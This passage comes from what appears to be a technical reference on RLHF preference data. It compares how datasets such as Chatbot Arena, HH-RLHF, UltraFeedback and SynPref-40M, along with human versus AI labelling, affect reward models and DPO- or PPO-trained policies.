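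The test data mattered more. A reward model trained on Arena votes correctly predicted 74% of other Arena votes but only 54% of HH-RLHF preferences. Meta had seen the same pattern in 2023, when a public reward model did well on familiar datasets but little better than chance on Meta's own.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, made a much broader comparison, training a separate reward model on each of 39 open datasets and another on all of them combined. They tested each one on seven benchmarks, including RM-Bench and a set of 16,000 human preferences from Chatbot Arena:

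| Training data | Average of seven benchmarks | Arena votes | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B preference mix (the best single dataset) | 69.4 | 63.1 | 71.4 |
| All datasets combined | 68.9 | 65.5 | 70.2 |
| UltraFeedback | 68.8 | 64.4 | 71.8 |
| HelpSteer3 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 70.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 63.6 | 61.5 | 66.3 |
| Chatbot Arena, 55K release | 62.5 | 67.1 | 55.6 |
| Chatbot Arena, 100K release | 61.7 | 69.4 | 58.4 |
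| HH-RLHF, harmlessness half | 44.8 | 41.9 | 56.3 |

The two Arena releases predicted Arena votes best but were among the worst datasets overall. A developer who wants to please Arena users would therefore rank these datasets in nearly the opposite order from one who wants to detect subtle errors. Combining all the datasets gave a slightly lower average than using the best one alone.

The harmlessness half of HH-RLHF came last by a wide margin. In Meta's table, the helpful and harmless halves both average 3.0 turns, so turn count does not predict this result. The preferred reply in the harmlessness half is often the less detailed one, and a reward model that learns this preference will do badly wherever detail helps.

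### Changing one component at a time

Comparisons between whole datasets cannot show which difference caused a result. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used purpose-built datasets to vary the annotations, the instructions (its word for prompts) and the response pairs separately. The researchers took prompts from existing collections and generated responses with 17 open models, including the one they planned to train, an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3. A 70-billion-parameter language model scored the responses from 0 to 9. The researchers then trained the Tulu 3 model with DPO, usually on 30,000 pairs, and tested it on up to six benchmarks.

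| Component | Better choice | Alternative | Advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation | Score one response at a time | Score two side by side | 2.0 |
| | | The same, with detailed guidelines and explanations | 3.1 |
| Instructions | Prompts on which different models' scores are close | Prompts that AI judges rate as high quality | 2.2 |
| | Context with several exchanges | Context with one | 0.7 on the second turn of MT-Bench, none on single-turn tests |
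| Response pairs | Scores 2 or 3 apart | Scores 1 apart | 1.3 |
| | | Scores at least 4 apart | 5.4 |
| | Chosen response scores at least 8 | Chosen response scores at most 6 | 9.4 |
| | One response from the policy, one from another model | Both from other models | 1.4 |
| | | Both from the policy | 2.6 |

Adding the better choices one at a time raised the average from 40.4 to 45.7 with only 14,000 pairs. The general pattern held with other prompts and another AI judge.

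The multi-exchange context result comes from a rare controlled test of turn count. Longer conversations helped slightly on the one measure that involved a follow-up message and nowhere else. But He et al. point out that most of the benchmarks consisted of single prompts, so they could hardly have shown an improvement in conversation.

Another experiment showed that knowing where a dataset's responses came from is not enough to predict how well it will train a policy. The researchers made three datasets in which half of the responses came from the policy and half from other models. When either kind of response could be the preferred one, the trained policy averaged 29.4 on three benchmarks. When the policy's own responses were always preferred, it averaged 23.4, and when they were always rejected, 15.9. The policy had averaged about 16.9 before preference training, so training on the last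 dataset lowered its score.

He and colleagues think the model learned superficial signs of who wrote each response. They add that always rejecting the policy's own responses makes DPO suppress the policy's normal way of writing. A separate reward model would avoid this suppression, but it could still learn the superficial signs. In PRISM, reward models similarly learned to favour certain chatbots' styles.

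All the labels in these experiments came from AI, so the results are limited evidence about human annotation. Scoring responses one at a time may work better for a language model because two long answers overload its context, while people often find comparison easier. The experiments also trained policies rather than reward models. DPO teaches a policy to write more like the chosen responses, so good chosen responses may help it in a way that does not carry over to a reward model. Lin and colleagues found that the scores implied by a DPO-trained policy were on average 3 percentage points less accurate on unfamiliar data than those of an ordinary reward model.

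### Labels from AI

Having AI models make most of the judgements is the strongest alternative to paying people for every one. The UltraFeedback and Nectar teams took prompts from existing datasets, generated responses with several chatbots and had GPT-4 judge them. Lin and colleagues count 340,000 pairs in UltraFeedback and 365,000 in Nectar, more than in any human-labelled dataset in their study.

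Reward models trained on GPT-4's judgements can predict human preferences well. In Lin and colleagues' table, the model trained on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, predicted Arena votes as accurately as the one trained on Arena votes. It also did best on WebGPT and on OpenAI's summaries, both labelled by humans. UltraFeedback was the largest training set, so its size may explain part of these results.

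*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback and preferences derived from averaged HelpSteer ratings often conflict with the scores of a specialised reward model. These conflicts can help find suspicious pairs, but they do not show whether the label or the reward model is wrong.

Liu and colleagues combined human and AI labels on a far larger scale in SynPref-40M. They gathered 40 million existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and checked them in two stages. The first stage covered about a million pairs and went through eight rounds:

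1. People verify the labels of a small set of pairs.
2. The researchers train a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and test it on the human-verified ones.
3. For each pair, a search finds up to eight similar unverified pairs, with more for those that the reward model got wrong or was unsure about.
4. Several language models label these new pairs. Their prompts include similar pairs with human labels as examples.
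5. The new labels go into the training data, and the next round begins.

In the second stage, nobody checked individual pairs. The researchers trained another reward model only on the human-verified data. They kept a pair if its original label agreed with this model and also with either the AI judges or the best reward model from the first stage.

This left 26 million pairs, of which people had fully verified fewer than 500,000. Liu and colleagues' best 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6. People who checked samples agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of those it had reversed.

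The new reward model also produced better policies. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks after training with it, compared with 34.4 after training with an older reward model more than three times as large as the new one.

Quantity alone did not produce these gains. In an earlier version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs produced a reward model no better than the one trained on the small starting set. Training on 290,000 checked pairs, 1.8% of the total, was enough to beat the previous best open model.

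### What people still add

Liu and colleagues tested the value of human judgement in the first round of their procedure. Having AI models filter the new pairs improved the average by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Showing those models similar pairs with human labels added another 0.9 points. Having people do the filtering raised the average 2.3 points above the starting model's.

The advantage grew over the eight rounds:

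| Data | Average after round 8 |
|---|---|
| Original labels, no filtering | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI and a reward model, no human labels | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human labels | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human labels, with rejected labels reversed and added | 83.0 |

Reversing rejected labels without human guidance helped much less, with a score of 74.5. This makes sense, because reversing a label improves the data only if the original label was wrong.

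How people labelled the data mattered as much as whether they took part. Liu and colleagues started from a reward model that averaged 71.0 and had the same annotators label three comparable sets of pairs under different conditions. The average rose to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, to 72.1 when they had AI-written notes on what a good answer should contain, and to 74.2 when they could also use search engines and language models to check facts and code.

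The three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the gain from unaided judgement may not be real. Most of the older human datasets in this reference rely on nearly unaided judgement. The results therefore support paying people who have time, instructions and tools much more than they support collecting quick, unaided votes.

Careful checking is expensive. Liu and colleagues illustrate a budget with assumed prices of 50 cents for a human label, 5 cents for an AI label guided by human examples and 1 cent per pair for automatic filtering. A developer who split $50,000 evenly between the two kinds of label could buy 50,000 human labels and 500,000 guided AI labels. The human price looks low for careful checking, because a WebGPT comparison took about ten minutes, and 50 cents for ten minutes is $3 an hour.

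The gap between human-guided and purely automatic filtering may also have narrowed since 2025, because current language models are stronger. The models that Liu and colleagues used for labelling together averaged 86.0 on the benchmarks, about the same as the best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs.

Even with better AI judges, there would still be reasons to ask people. Liu and colleagues had annotators follow guidelines for each pair instead of giving their own preferences, and they acknowledge that this may miss what minorities prefer. Datasets like PRISM and Community Alignment are designed to record differences between people's preferences, which AI labels can only estimate.

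Developers still use paid annotations. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes how NVIDIA trained a family of reasoning models, lists 82,000 pairs for its reward model, about 50,000 of them from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The remainder includes artificial pairs in which a weaker model wrote the good response and a stronger model wrote the bad one, for example by answering a slightly different question. If the stronger model had written the good responses instead, the pairs would have been too easy, because the reward model could have picked the stronger model's writing without judging the answer.

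### Matching the reward model to the policy

The PPO experiments in *RewardBench 2* showed that a reward model that does well on benchmarks can still be a poor choice for a given policy if it comes from a different line of models or was trained on different prompts. The policy was the same version of Tulu 3 that He and colleagues used. Several reward models built on Llama Instruct had high benchmark scores but hardly helped, even though Llama Instruct and Tulu 3 descend from the same Llama base model. Starting from a different model hurt performance more than training on different prompts, and weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap.

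The mismatch mattered less for best-of-N sampling. The researchers used 113 reward models to select from 16 answers by the same Tulu policy, and benchmark scores had a 0.87 correlation with the quality of the selected answers. The reward models could therefore score Tulu's ordinary answers well enough. A mismatched reward model's errors probably have more effect during PPO, which moves the policy towards answers it would not normally produce.

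The researchers advise developers to train a reward model from their own model, using the data and training recipe of a good existing one. This is a reason to release preference data as well as finished reward models. Combining sources also helps. Skywork's preference data was better for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and Tulu's was better for factual accuracy. Training on both beat training on either one with every starting model. Liu and colleagues' result for all datasets combined suggests that adding data stops helping when the added data is poor.

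### How much turn and word counts reveal about a source

*Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, October 2026) measured how distinctive conversation datasets are. Suh and Chang took 50,000 English conversations from each of seven collections, including HH-RLHF and the 2025 Arena release, and trained classifiers to guess which collection a conversation came from. They hid the chatbot's replies and deleted obvious clues, such as the placeholders that some collections use for names.

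One test used WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat (a set of conversations that users had shared publicly). None of the three contains preference labels.

| Information given to the classifier | Correct source |
|---|---|
| None (chance) | 33.3% |
| Number of turns | 36.4% |
| Number of turns and of words the user wrote | 38.8% |
| The user's first message | 68.8% |
| All of the user's messages | 72.5% |
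| The user's messages and the chatbot's replies | 94.2% |

Turn and word counts were barely better than guessing for identifying which of the three collections a conversation came from, because the collections overlap so much in both. A single user message was often enough to identify the collection.

Two collections can also differ greatly even when their averages match. Suh and Chang selected conversations so that pairs of collections matched in topic, task, type of follow-up, average number of turns and average length of user messages. The classifiers still identified the source 75% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 79% to 86% before matching.

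The test did not include response length, so it does not show that average response lengths are equally uninformative. It also did not involve reward models. The second half of the study is about simulated users, which are language models that play the user in conversations so that developers can test chatbots. The simulated users took on the habits of their training data, which changed the test results. One chatbot solved between 9.6% and 26.8% of the same maths problems, depending on which collection the simulated user was trained on.

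HH-RLHF was the easiest collection to recognise, with 86% of its conversations correctly identified in the seven-way test. A simulated user trained on it predicted HH-RLHF's messages very well but was the worst of the simulated users on every other collection. Across all 21 pairs of collections, the easier it was to tell two collections apart, the worse simulated users trained on one did on the other. The correlation was 0.80 for one base model and 0.86 for another.

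If reward models behave in the same way, a developer could use such a classifier before any training to compare a dataset's prompts with those the policy will receive. *RewardBench 2* gives some reason to expect this to work, since PPO did worse there when the two sets of prompts differed, but Suh and Chang did not test it.
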